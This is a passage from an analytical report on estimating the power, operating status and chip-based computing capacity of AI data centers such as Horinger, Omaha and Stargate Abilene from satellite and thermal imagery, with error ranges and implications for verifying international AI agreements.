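Epoch AI also judges that a 200 MW substation can power the first two buildings, which is hard to reconcile with a peak PUE of 1.4. At that ratio, two buildings with 103 MW of IT power each would need 288 MW, so the substation could not run them at full load without the site's gas turbines. Epoch AI may have compared the substation's capacity with the IT power alone. The overheads may also be smaller than it assumes, but even with no overhead the two buildings would need 206 MW.

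Images are more useful at Abilene for showing how much of the announced capacity is in place. On 15 January 2026, Building 4 had about 80 percent of its chillers, and several other buildings had few or none. Building 6 still had none on 24 March. Crusoe's figure of 103 MW per building is for the finished design, so multiplying it by the number of roofs would have greatly overestimated the load the campus could run that winter.

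### Estimates from floor area

A simpler approach is to predict power from the size of the building. The analyst needs only an outline of the roof, which is visible in free images, and can make the estimate before any cooling equipment arrives. *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) used an early version of this approach to fill in missing capacities, with a model trained on American data centers whose capacities were known. Floor area was by far the most important input, and the model explained about 77 percent of the variation in capacity (R² = 0.77).

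That sample ranged from 0.04 to 325 MW. Such a wide range makes a high R² easier to get, because a model that only separates small sites from large ones already explains much of the variation. In 2026 the group trained a new model on hyperscale data centers only, using floor area, climate and electricity grid region. Guidi and colleagues tested it in several ways.

| Sites held back for the test | R² | Mean absolute error | Root mean square error |
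|---|---|---|---|
| One random selection | 0.81 | 8.1 MW | 12.5 MW |
| Repeated random selections | 0.49 | 10.4 MW | 20.0 MW |
| Whole states | 0.61 | 11.8 MW | 18.4 MW |
| Whole grid regions | 0.67 | 12.3 MW | 18.0 MW |
| Whole climate categories | 0.28 | 13.5 MW | 27.2 MW |

The first row shows that a single test can be misleading. When Guidi and colleagues repeated the random selection, the R² fell from 0.81 to 0.49. They regard the last row as the right measure of the model's accuracy in places unlike those in the training data. They recommend the model only for filling in a few missing values, and used it for six of their 403 sites.

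The floor-area model's mean error of 10.4 MW is about 26 percent of the study's average site capacity of 39.9 MW. This appears only slightly worse than the accuracy Epoch AI expects from its own estimates, but the floor-area model was tested on held-out sites, while Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 is partly a judgement. The two methods also cover different kinds of buildings. A building at Abilene needs about 144 MW, more than three times the study's average. Models that combine many decision trees, as this one does, extrapolate poorly to buildings larger than those in their training data.

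The bigger problem is that floor area doesn't show how densely the owner has packed the computers. Guidi and colleagues found an average of about 1.6 kilowatts of facility power per square metre, but the middle half of their sites ranged from 1.1 to 2.1. Their 2024 sample, which included smaller data centers, averaged about 1.0. They could not separate AI sites, whose cabinets draw far more power, from the rest, so applying their average to an AI building could easily give less than half the true figure. Measuring only the roof of a two-storey building causes a similar error.

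Floor area is more useful for catching large mistakes. At 1.6 kilowatts per square metre, a 1.5 GW data center would need about 940,000 square metres of floor. Even at five times that density, it would need almost 190,000 square metres. The size of the Wisconsin building made Epoch AI doubt its cooling estimate before it knew what the machines were.

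## Signs that a building is running

A hall with a roof and a full row of chillers may still have no electricity, or have electricity but no computers. A building is structurally complete when its shell and outdoor equipment are in place, energised when power reaches it, and computing at load when its servers draw a large part of the power it can supply. Months can pass between these states, and a big campus may have buildings in all three.

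Reports often call any of these states "operational" or "powered up". The Tom's Hardware headline *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* suggests a gigawatt of running computers, but according to the article, Z.ai, a Chinese AI developer, has switched on only part of the finished site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, a page on another Chinese campus, forecasts that Building 9 will be operational by the end of 2026, based on how long earlier buildings took. At the time of the forecast, all the chillers were in place but the roof was unfinished.

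Sources can disagree about when even a well-documented building opened. SynMax reports that the first two buildings at Stargate Abilene came online on 31 July 2025 according to IIR Energy, but on 30 September according to Crusoe, the developer. Epoch AI judged both buildings "likely fully operational" from an image taken on 26 September. Both dates could be right, since IIR Energy may have recorded the first power and Crusoe the formal opening.

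Testing makes it harder to tell whether a building is running. Before the servers arrive, contractors often test the power and cooling systems with load banks, which are electric heaters that give off as much heat as the servers would. During these tests, the fans turn and the chillers warm up.

| Sign | What it establishes | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Vapour above a cooling tower | Warm water is evaporating there | A test with load banks |
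| Coloured fringes on a fan | The fan is turning | Wind, or a test |
| Parked cars | People are on site | Contractors fitting out the halls |
| No crane | Heavy lifting has stopped | A pause in construction |
| Warm transformer | The transformer is probably energised | Sunlight |
| Warm chillers | The chillers are probably running | Sunlight, or a test |

### Vapour and moving fans

A cooling tower blows out warm air that is almost saturated with water. When this air mixes with cold outside air, the mixture may contain more water than it can hold as vapour, and the excess condenses into a white plume. For example, saturated air at 25 °C contains about 23 grams of water per cubic metre. If it mixes with an equal volume of half-saturated air at 0 °C, the mixture is at about 12.5 °C and contains almost 13 grams per cubic metre, but can hold only 11. On a dry afternoon at 35 °C, the same tower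 could evaporate more water and produce no visible plume.

Vapour is good evidence that a cooling tower is rejecting heat, but in warm, dry weather its absence is only weak evidence that the tower is idle. Winter images are the most useful because many office buildings need little cooling then, while a data center has to reject heat all year round, as Jagdale and Aljbour (2024) note in *Data Center Heat Reuse*. Air-cooled chillers produce no vapour plume because they don't evaporate water.

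Spinning fans can leave coloured fringes in a satellite image because most high-resolution satellites record each colour with a separate row of detectors. The rows are millimetres apart inside the camera, so they record the same point on the ground at slightly different times, as Krauß (2014) explains in *Exploiting Satellite Focal Plane Geometry for Automatic Extraction of Traffic Flow*. When the colours are combined, a roof lines up but a moving car appears as several coloured copies.

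The delay depends on the satellite. WorldView-2, an American commercial satellite, records neighbouring colours in the same group 0.008 seconds apart and its two groups about 0.3 seconds apart. Airbus's Pléiades satellites record the colours and the sharper black-and-white image about 0.15 seconds apart. *Detection of Moving Objects in Earth Observation Satellite Images* (2024) gives about 0.39 seconds between colours for the satellites of the American company Planet.

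Sentinel-2 records different spectral bands at slightly different times, with delays ranging from 0.03 to almost 2.6 seconds, according to Brockmann Consult's *Over the North Sea*. These delays make an aeroplane over the Mediterranean appear as a series of multicoloured traces in EU Space's *Image of the day*. But Sentinel-2's 10-metre pixels are too coarse to show cooling fans.

Krauß worked on vehicles and aircraft, but the same delay should affect fan blades. If a fan 5.5 metres across makes 150 turns a minute, it turns through 135° during a 0.15-second delay, and its blade tips travel about 6.5 metres. When the supplier merges the black-and-white image with the colours, the blades' colours no longer match their outlines. Mandroux, Dagobert and colleagues had a similar problem with wind turbines, so their detector uses only the blue band to avoid blur from the rotating blades.

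A turning fan doesn't always produce a fringe. If the fan in this example had eight identical blades, they would be 45° apart, so a turn of 135° would put each blade exactly where another had been. The sign is useful mainly for cooling towers and large dry coolers, because a chiller fan about a metre across is smaller than one colour pixel from Vantor's newest satellites.

Krauß's test on traffic also suggests that a missing fringe is weak evidence. His software found only 51 percent of the 4,020 moving vehicles that students had marked in a WorldView-2 image of Munich. It typically missed vehicles with little contrast against the road. Forty-three percent of its detections matched no marked vehicle, although some of these were real vehicles the students had overlooked.

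Height can also separate the colours. CESBIO, a French research laboratory, attributes the coloured copies of an aeroplane near Vancouver to both its speed and its altitude. For buildings, the effect of height is negligible. On Pléiades, a height of 300 metres separates the colours by half a metre, so a fan 20 metres above the ground would show a separation of about 3 centimetres. Poorly aligned colour bands are a more likely source of error, but they would also put fringes on the edges of the roof. Wind can also turn a fan that is switched off.

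Cars and cranes are weaker signs. The Federation of American Scientists says vehicles show only that staff are probably on site. They could equally belong to electricians, and fitting out a hall may take more people than running it. A departed crane suggests the heavy outdoor work is over, but the indoor work may have months to go. A crane still on site doesn't prove the building is idle, because an operator can start some halls while contractors finish others.

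### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Epoch AI used all of these optical signs at Huawei's Horinger campus in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia. The table follows the chronology in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Buildings 1 to 3 are in the West Zone and Buildings 4 to 6 are in the South Zone. The campus also has a North Zone, but it lacks the cooling capacity that would suggest AI work.

| Date | Evidence | Buildings judged operational | IT power |
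|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October 2023 | Land clearing begins in all three zones after an official ceremony | None | – |
| 24 February 2025 | Building 1 structurally complete; Building 4 complete except for several cooling towers; shells of Buildings 2 and 5 under construction | None | – |
| 8 June 2025 | Paving and landscaping mostly complete around Building 4; Building 5 still needs cooling and backup generators | None | – |
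| 11 June 2025 | Fringes on some of Building 1's cooling-tower fans | 1 | 42 MW |
| 5 March 2026 | Vapour above some of Building 1's towers; no vapour at Building 4, and a crane over it | 1 | 42 MW |
| 12 May 2026 | Fringes on some of Building 4's fans and cars in front; Building 5 almost complete | 1, 4 | 87 MW |
| 7 June 2026 | Building 2 structurally complete, with construction equipment around it | 1, 4 | 87 MW |
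| 18 August 2026 | Fringes on some of Building 5's fans; Building 6 under construction; Building 3 not started | 1, 4, 5 | 170 MW |
| 22 December 2026 (estimate) | Completion filing for Building 2, plus three months | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 216 MW |
| 17 February 2028 (estimate) | Building 6, from earlier construction times | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 351 MW |

The date for Building 1, 11 June 2025, is the latest its fans could have started; they may have started at any time after the building was structurally complete on 24 February. The vapour in March 2026 usefully supports the conclusion that the building was running, because it is a different kind of evidence and a brief test in June would not explain it.

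Epoch AI's most careful judgement was about Building 4 on 5 March 2026. The building had its cooling towers by then, but none showed any vapour. Warm or dry weather can't easily explain this, because Building 1's towers did show vapour on the same date. A crane also suggested that work was continuing. Epoch AI concluded that Building 4 was not yet operating at full capacity, which leaves open that a few of its halls were running.

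Epoch AI's power totals count each building as either off or fully running. In March, Epoch AI added nothing for Building 4. In May, it saw the fringes and the cars parked between the hall and the backup generators, and added 45 MW. Neither sign shows that the building went from almost no load to full load in 68 days.

Building 4 also shows why structural completion is a poor substitute for signs of operation. It lacked only some cooling towers in February 2025, but Epoch AI did not judge it operational until more than 14 months later. Adding Epoch AI's default of 150 days to the February date, without its check on the cooling equipment, would have put the start of operation in July 2025.

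The judgement about Building 5 affects the campus total most and rests on less evidence. On 18 August 2026, Epoch AI classed the building as operational because it was structurally complete and some of its fans had fringes. That raised the total from 87 to 170 MW. If contractors were only testing the cooling system that day, the total was 83 MW too high. A winter image with vapour above most of the building's towers would be much stronger evidence.

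No sign of operation supports the December 2026 date for Building 2. According to a local government announcement, a "completion acceptance filing" for the building was made around 23 September. Epoch AI treated this as the date of structural completion, because there had been little construction activity by mid-August, and added three months for fitting out the servers. But in its own entry for 7 June, Epoch AI describes the building as already structurally complete. Adding three months to that date gives early September, three and a half months earlier than the December estimate.

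For Building 6, Epoch AI averaged two construction times. Earlier Horinger buildings took about two years from the start of the shell to nearly full capacity, and Epoch AI estimates 550 days for a similar building at Huawei's campus in Wuhu. As Building 4 shows, one late delivery of cooling equipment could make such an average badly wrong.

### Heat from roofs, chillers and transformers

Thermal images can show that a machine is on even if its fans are too small to produce fringes. But they record surface temperatures, and most of a data center's heat leaves as warm or moist air, which is largely transparent to a thermal camera.

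In thermal images, the roof of a data hall often doesn't show whether the servers are running, because insulation and liquid cooling keep their heat away from it. Chillers are more useful to check because their coils run hotter than the air. A cooling tower can be misleading because evaporation cools it, so on a sunny afternoon a tower in heavy use may look colder than the roof next to it.

A transformer gives off some heat whenever it is energised, even if the halls it serves are empty. The heat from its windings rises with the square of the current, so they produce a quarter as much heat at half load as at full load. A warm transformer is therefore good evidence that a site has power, but weaker evidence that computers are using it.

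HotSat-2, which the company SatVu launched on 30 March 2026, has pixels as small as 3.5 metres, according to the Federation. The Federation expects useful signatures of buildings and equipment to be visible at that resolution but leaves testing this to future research. A large air-cooled chiller is typically two or three metres wide, less than one pixel. An analyst could probably see that a row of chillers was warm, but could not reliably pick out one idle machine among running ones.

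Public thermal satellites have much coarser resolution. Landsat 8 and 9, the American government's main land-imaging satellites, record heat in 100-metre pixels. Suppose the cooling machines cover 500 square metres and are 10 °C warmer than their surroundings. They would fill about 40 pixels at 3.5-metre resolution, enough to show the full temperature difference. In a Landsat image, they would cover a twentieth of one pixel and raise its average temperature by only half a degree, which a passing cloud or a change in the wind could hide. Landsat may still detect heat from a large campus as a whole, but it can't show which building is running.

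Sunlight is the main source of confusion in thermal images. A dark roof or car park can be hotter than a running machine at midday, and concrete stays warm well into the evening. Images from shortly before dawn are best, although by then cooler air may have slowed the fans. Wind and rain cool surfaces, and bare metal looks colder than it is because it emits little infrared radiation and reflects the cold sky. The most reliable comparison is between images of the same machines, taken at the same hour and in similar weather, before and after the supposed opening date. Comparing the building with an identical hall known to be empty would also work.

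SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) makes much stronger claims to investors who might become customers. It promises "near real-time" proof that a data center has started running, often days or weeks before any announcement, and round-the-clock monitoring in any weather. Thermal images can't be used in all weather, because thermal infrared doesn't pass through thick cloud. SatVu also published this in January, before its second thermal satellite was in orbit, and one satellite in low orbit can't watch a site continuously.

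SatVu says its thermal image of a bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas, reveals exactly which substation units and other machines are active and under load. The image may well show which ones were warm, but SatVu gives no metered power data to check the claim about load. A bitcoin mine is also an easy case for thermal imaging if its machines run at a steady, high load.

Drones and aircraft can get close enough to distinguish individual machines, as in the thermal photographs of xAI's turbines in Memphis. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to decide whether a data center is operational. Video can also show the fans turning.

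At Stargate Abilene, SynMax's drone found elevated heat across all the cooling equipment of the first two buildings, and SynMax concluded that both were fully operational. The heat is good evidence that the cooling was on throughout both buildings, which fringes on a few fans can't show. But SynMax's figure of 120 MW per building is a capacity, and the equipment would also be warm at a lower load. The thermal images could help choose between the two opening dates only if the drone flew between 31 July and 30 September.

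The Memphis, Abilene and Rockdale images are demonstrations at known sites. A quantitative test would involve photographing one building at several known loads, in different seasons, and publishing the temperatures alongside the metered power.

### Infrared and concealed data centers

A data center has to release the heat its computing hardware produces. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, call infrared imaging "particularly promising" for detecting concealed data centers because this heat is difficult to mask. However, satellites detect temperature, which an operator can keep down by spreading the heat over a large area or volume.

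Wasil and colleagues write that a country could hide a data center's heat by building underground or by pumping the heat into a large body of water. A river that carries 100 cubic metres of water a second would warm by only about 0.24 °C if it absorbed 100 MW of heat. The water near the outlet would be warmer before it mixed, so a sharp thermal image might still show it if the analyst looked in the right place. They also point out that a country could disguise a data center as another high-energy facility, such as a power plant, so that its heat would be visible but look normal.

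The thermal evidence from Memphis, Abilene and Rockdale offers little support for using infrared to find a data center that its owner has tried to hide, because the observers already knew where to point the camera and what the machines were. Infrared is more promising for checking whether a known site is running.

### How much of the capacity is in use

Vapour, fringes and heat can all show that some equipment is on, but estimating what percentage of capacity is in use is much harder. Counting the fans that are turning doesn't work, because an operator can run every fan slowly instead of switching some off. The Federation says that images can't show fan speed, and the fringes don't solve this. Dividing the distance between the coloured copies by the delay gives the speed of a car, but a fan with eight identical blades looks the same after a turn of 15°, 60° or 105°.

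Even vehicle speeds can be miscalculated. *Detection of Moving Objects in Earth Observation Satellite Images* explains that a Planet image combines strips recorded at different times. An object that crosses from one strip to the next can appear to change speed by a factor of about 0.5 or 1.5 even though its real speed is constant.

Even if the fan speed were known, the number of computers being cooled could vary widely, because the heat a fan removes also depends on the weather.

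At Horinger, Epoch AI multiplies the buildings' capacity by 76 percent, a figure from a document that reports the share of racks in use across the whole Horinger New Area. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a news report on Epoch AI's analysis, gives a capacity of 286 MW for the four buildings with dense cooling. Multiplying that by 0.76 gives 217 MW, almost exactly the total Epoch AI expects once Building 2 is running.

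Epoch AI also compared its estimate with the substation's 304 MW and the backup generators' 230 MW, but these are capacities too, so they can't show how full the halls are. The 170 MW for the three running buildings implies a full capacity of about 224 MW. If Huawei had filled only half its racks, that figure would be 112 MW, and the August image could have shown the same fringes on the same fans.

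## From electrical power to installed chips

To turn megawatts into a number of chips, an analyst has to know how much electricity each chip needs. That depends on the type of chip, which no outside image shows. Epoch AI uses this formula:

chip quantity = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the maximum power the manufacturer specifies for one AI chip alone. The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking in the same server, and the IT overhead covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI sets the IT overhead at 1.14 for every chip, based on expert advice and Nvidia's design for the GB200 NVL72 cabinet. It calculates the server overhead of Nvidia chips from data sheets. For other companies' chips, it uses a combined factor of 1.74 for both overheads, also based on the Nvidia cabinet.

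The number of chips then gives the computing capacity:

H100-equivalents = chip quantity × peak 8-bit operations per second of each chip / (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The number in the denominator is the peak of a single H100.

### A 100 MW example

Suppose a site has 100 MW of IT power and uses all of it for AI. Nvidia's DGX H100, a server with eight H100s, draws up to 10.2 kW, or 1.275 kW per chip. With the IT overhead, each chip needs 1.45 kW. The newer B200 chip, in a GB200 NVL72 cabinet, draws up to 1.2 kW on its own, or 2.09 kW after multiplying by the factor of 1.74.

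An analyst can estimate the power needed per Huawei Ascend 910C from figures for the Horinger campus. According to Xataka, Epoch AI estimates that the campus's 170 MW supports about 105,000 of these chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, which works out to about 1.5 kW per chip, including overheads. Xataka puts the 910C's performance at 76 percent of an H100's.

| Chip | Power per chip, with overheads | Chips in 100 MW | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
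|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.45 kW | 69,000 | 1 | 69,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.09 kW | 48,000 | 2.53 | 121,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1.5 kW | 67,000 | 0.76 | 51,000 |

The site with B200s has the fewest chips but the most computing capacity, so a chip count is of little use for estimating capacity unless you know the chip type. All three sites could look the same from outside.

The B200 performs 2.4 times as many operations per watt as the 910C, which is close to the ratio for complete systems. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) found in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that the GB200 NVL72 performs 2.6 times as many operations per watt as Huawei's system of 384 Ascend 910Cs. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives 2.3 for the same comparison.

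The factor of 1.74 is harder to justify for Huawei's servers. Huawei connects its chips entirely with optical links and uses 14 transceivers per chip, according to Patel and colleagues. A copper-wired Nvidia cabinet avoids most of the power those transceivers use. If Huawei's overhead is higher than Nvidia's, a given number of megawatts supports fewer Huawei chips than the formula predicts.

Specifications can also overstate usable performance by a factor of two. Nvidia normally quotes performance "with sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation and doubles the quoted figure. Most AI work can't use it, so Epoch AI halves the figure. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* lists Nvidia's H200 at 4 petaFLOPS (4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) and Huawei's planned Ascend 960DT at 2. The H200 figure is with sparsity.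 If Huawei's is without it, the two chips have about the same peak performance.

Nvidia's product names cause a similar problem. A GB200 contains two B200s, but Epoch AI finds that industry sources who mention 50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips usually mean 50,000 B200s.

### Computing capacity per megawatt

Epoch AI's estimates for three sites show how much the assumed chip affects the computing capacity estimated per megawatt. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger campus has 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW, or about 480 per megawatt, and that Google's Omaha site has 199,000 on 237 MW, or about 840 per megawatt. For Stargate UAE, a campus under construction in Abu Dhabi, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects 2.02 million on 1,000 MW in early 2028, or 2,020 per megawatt.

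These averages combine chips of different ages. Subtracting successive totals in Epoch AI's timelines gives separate figures for each group of buildings.

| Buildings | Opening | IT power | H100-equivalents | Per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger 1, 4 and 5 | By August 2026 | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |
| Horinger 6 | February 2028 (forecast) | 135 MW | 37,000 | 270 |
| Omaha 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 | 510 |
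| Omaha 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 | 610 |
| Omaha 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 | 1,400 |
| Omaha 4 | January 2028 (forecast) | 79 MW | 304,000 | 3,800 |
| Omaha 5 | July 2028 (forecast) | 79 MW | 401,000 | 5,100 |
| Stargate UAE 1 and 2 | December 2026 (forecast) | 200 MW | 253,000 | 1,270 |
| Rest of Stargate UAE | January 2028 (forecast) | 800 MW | 1,768,000 | 2,210 |

Omaha is the clearest case because Epoch AI assigns every building the same power. Its estimate for Building 5 is ten times that for Building 1, and the whole difference comes from the chips it expects Google to have when each building opens. Even the estimates for Buildings 1 and 3 differ by a factor of 2.8, twice the error Epoch AI expects in its power estimates.

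A limit on megawatts is therefore a poor long-term substitute for a limit on computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* makes this point in general terms, and the Omaha figures illustrate it. 100,000 H100-equivalents need about 198 MW at Building 1's ratio, 71 MW at Building 3's, and only 20 MW at the ratio forecast for Building 5.

Horinger's Building 6, by contrast, has a lower ratio than the older buildings. Epoch AI assumes it will hold the Ascend 950DT, which has a peak of 1 petaFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic, compared with about 1.5 for the 910C. The lower peak doesn't mean the new chip is worse at running AI models. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns that H100-equivalents leave out memory capacity, memory bandwidth and software. Memory bandwidth matters a great deal when a model is answering users, and the 950DT has 2.5 times as much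 as Huawei's 950PR, with the same 8-bit peak, according to the specifications in Tom's Hardware.

### Where each number comes from

Satellite images supply only part of the estimate for Horinger.

| Input | Source | Visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Number and size of cooling machines | Satellite images | Yes |
| Cooling capacity of each machine | Epoch AI's cooling model | No, inferred from size |
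| Which buildings are running | Fringes, vapour and cars in images | Partly |
| Share of racks in use | A report on the Horinger New Area | No |
| Type of chip | Huawei's estimated chip sales and an assumed delivery lag | No |
| Server and IT overheads | Specifications of an Nvidia cabinet | No |
| Performance of each chip | Published specifications | No |

When Epoch AI infers a data center's chip type from the owner's purchases, it assumes that chips start operating one quarter after their sale. It therefore assumes that a Microsoft data center that was running by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia B200s, and that a Google site that opened in the first quarter of 2026 uses a mix of two generations of TPU, Google's own AI chip.

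According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site doubles every 10 months and the record for computing capacity every 7, so computing capacity per megawatt at the record sites doubles about every 23 months. An estimate of computing capacity that assumes chips go into service after three months, when they actually take nine, will therefore be about 20 percent too high. Misjudging the chips' age by a year changes the estimate by a factor of 1.4, as much as the expected error in power.

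Sales records also cover a company's total purchases but don't identify which building received the chips. A company that owns two generations of chips may put the old ones in a new hall. It may also replace the chips in an old hall, and if the new ones suit the existing power and cooling, the building's exterior doesn't have to change. If Google refitted Omaha's Building 1 with the chips assumed for Building 3, the building's capacity would rise from 40,000 to 111,000 H100-equivalents.

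Epoch AI bases its estimate of xAI's total chips on its analysis of xAI's data centers, and its estimate of Amazon's total partly on Amazon's data centers. Using those totals to estimate the chips in those same data centers would be circular, so Epoch AI relies only on the independent parts of its ownership data. This is the right precaution, but it leaves less evidence for xAI and Amazon than for companies whose purchases are known from other sources.

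Epoch AI's current total for Omaha also counts forecast capacity as if it were already operating. Building 3 accounts for 111,000 of the 199,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI estimated that it opened on 30 June 2026 because little construction work remained in mid-May. The total would be 136,000 if Building 3 opened on time but with the same chips as Building 2, and 88,000 if it was still empty.

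The Stargate UAE projection relies least on images. The one high-resolution image that Epoch AI lists dates from November 2025 and shows two partly built halls. There was no clear evidence of the other eight halls, and the type of cooling is unknown. The one-gigawatt figure comes from company announcements, and the opening dates come from comparisons with Ajman and Stargate Abilene.

The number of chips in that projection may not be based on the power. The 253,000 H100-equivalents for the first two buildings equal 100,000 chips with a B200's performance. The remaining 1.768 million match 200,000 of Nvidia's R200 chips at the 17.5 petaFLOPS in Tom's Hardware's table. Epoch AI also notes that reported export agreements suggest that the Emirati company G42, Oracle or both can acquire 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. These round numbers suggest that the projection is three years of purchases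 under that allowance. If so, a change in American export policy would affect the projection more than any change visible in satellite images.

### Rack occupancy at Horinger

Epoch AI applies the 76 percent rack occupancy reported for the Horinger New Area to Building 6, for example. The building can reportedly hold 100,000 accelerators, so Epoch AI counts 76,000. Each is equivalent to about half an H100, which gives roughly 38,000 H100-equivalents, close to the 37,000 in Epoch AI's forecast.

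The power figures for the other buildings already seem to include the adjustment, so taking 76 percent of the 170 MW or the 81,000 H100-equivalents would apply it twice. The adjustment is easy to confuse with the 910C's performance relative to an H100, which also happens to be 76 percent.

The average rack occupancy for a whole district is weak evidence about one company's new halls. Huawei says it can't make enough AI chips to meet Chinese demand, so it may be filling its own racks first or leaving them empty while it supplies customers. Even an occupied rack might not contain AI chips or run at full power.

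Epoch AI describes no such adjustment for Omaha. If Google had also filled only 76 percent of its racks, the site would have about 151,000 H100-equivalents instead of 199,000. An operator's records or an inspection could establish how many racks are filled at either site.

### How wide the range is

The errors in the power, chip and occupancy estimates multiply. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4. For Horinger, a factor of 1.3 for occupancy would allow for anywhere from 58 to 99 percent of the racks being occupied. A factor of 1.25 for the chips seems reasonable, because Huawei almost certainly uses its own chips but the mix of models and the overheads are uncertain. The occupancy and chip factors are judgements.

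If the three errors are independent and each factor covers about 80 percent of cases, they combine as follows:

combined factor = exp(√((ln 1.4)² + (ln 1.3)² + (ln 1.25)²)) ≈ 1.62

The estimate of 81,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger then becomes a range of about 50,000 to 131,000. The power error is the largest of the three at this site, and alone would give a range of 58,000 to 113,000. If all three errors were in the same direction, the estimate could be off by a factor of 2.3.

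The range is much wider if the owner is unknown. A 100 MW site could have 51,000 H100-equivalents if it used the 910C or 121,000 if it used the B200. Including the error in the power estimate widens this to between 36,000 and 169,000, a nearly fivefold range. A separate estimate for each chip is then more informative than a single figure in the middle, which may not correspond to any real chip.

Some conclusions hold despite errors of this size. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data center. Even if the Horinger estimate were too low by a factor of 2.3, the campus would still have only about 16 percent of Colossus 2's estimated capacity. Ranking Horinger against a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be much less reliable.

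### The dispute over what images can show

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz have doubts about tracking computing power from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists reports these doubts and concedes their point about the chips, concluding that images are better suited to checking construction than to measuring computing. It replies mainly that images have other uses, which doesn't contradict Heim and Pilz's argument.

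The two sides differ more over power, which Heim and Pilz also considered hard to extract from images. The Federation cites xAI's Colossus, for which it puts Epoch AI's estimates at roughly 200 to 500 MW and considers them in line with a published capacity of 300 MW. This is only a modest success because the range is so wide. If it refers to IT power, it would fit anything from 138,000 to 345,000 H100s. xAI's site reportedly has 200,000 chips, which would need about 290 MW of IT power if they were all H100s. Epoch AI considers estimates based on a known number of chips more trustworthy than those based on cooling, though the number is harder to obtain.

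Heim and Pilz are right about the number and type of chips, and Omaha shows how large the resulting errors could be. Epoch AI's later work has weakened their argument about power. An estimate within a factor of 1.4 is enough to distinguish a 100 MW site from a 500 MW one, although it measures capacity, not consumption.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips from production through resale instead of tracking data centers. Epoch AI's method already depends on sales estimates for the chip type, so better sales records would improve its figures more than sharper images would. But sales records can't show whether a hall has a roof or a power supply, and a buyer can move chips after delivery, so the records and images are most useful together.

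### Reading rack rows from the foundations

The Federation of American Scientists suggests that foundations show where the rows of racks will go. If so, an analyst could estimate a hall's capacity from the number of rows.

The Federation gives no example of such a count, even though it had several images of the exposed foundations at Ajman. Such a count would be difficult. An AI cabinet covers only about two pixels in a 50-centimetre image, and builders install it long after the roof is on. Before the roof goes on, an analyst might see trenches, pipe openings or column spacing that could indicate the rows, but pipes and cables often run overhead, and a plain slab can suit many layouts.

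Even an accurate count of racks would not show how much power they use. One of Ajman's planned 5 MW halls could supply 500 ordinary racks at 10 kW each, or about 38 racks of B200s at 132 kW each. If the hall's power were already known, dividing it by the number of racks would give the power per rack. A result near 10 kW would suggest ordinary computing, while one above 100 kW would point to recent AI chips.

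The owner could still change the design. Ajman's foundations were exposed in spring 2025, more than a year and a half before the building was due to open, and chips can change a good deal in that time. The idea is reasonable, but there is no evidence yet that it is accurate. Analysts could test it by counting rows in old images of foundations and comparing the results with floor plans from permits.

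### What the computers are doing

High power consumption doesn't prove that a site runs AI. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 American cryptocurrency mines with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports that a mine in Rockdale, Texas, where SatVu took its thermal image, uses 700 MW. An analyst who mistook a 700 MW mine for a data center full of B200s would estimate that it had about 850,000 H100-equivalents instead of zero.

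The outdoor equipment can help tell them apart. A mine can stop during a power cut, so it has less need for long rows of backup generators. Dense cooling, which Horinger's North Zone lacks, is a sign of AI. Neither sign is decisive, particularly for scientific supercomputers, which also use a lot of power in a small space.

The user of the chips is often harder to identify than the owner. Epoch AI is confident that Google owns the chips in Omaha, but calls its suggestion that Google DeepMind uses them "speculative". At Stargate UAE, however, it names OpenAI as the user and G42 only as the likely owner. A data center's location is also a poor guide to who uses its chips, because customers can rent them remotely. ChinaTalk therefore counts both the chips inside China and those abroad that China can access when it estimates the country's computing capacity.

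Images also can't show whether a data center is used for training models or for inference, which is running finished models for users. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data center in Inner Mongolia and use them only for inference, according to people familiar with the plan cited by TechNode (2026). The chips would provide about 81,000 H100-equivalents and fill only part of the site, which DeepSeek eventually wants to expand to a gigawatt. A full gigawatt would suggest about 270,000 H100-equivalents, more than three times as many, at the ratio Epoch AI uses for the same chip in Horinger's Building 6.

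Proposals for checking international agreements therefore include on-site inspections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls for inspectors to verify the presence and amount of computing equipment at suspected sites. Inspectors could count the chips and read their model numbers, but would need other evidence to learn what the chips had been running. The operator's explanation may be doubtful. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of a major AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. Checking such a claim would require the operator's computing records or monitoring equipment at the site.

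## Searching imagery for unlisted sites

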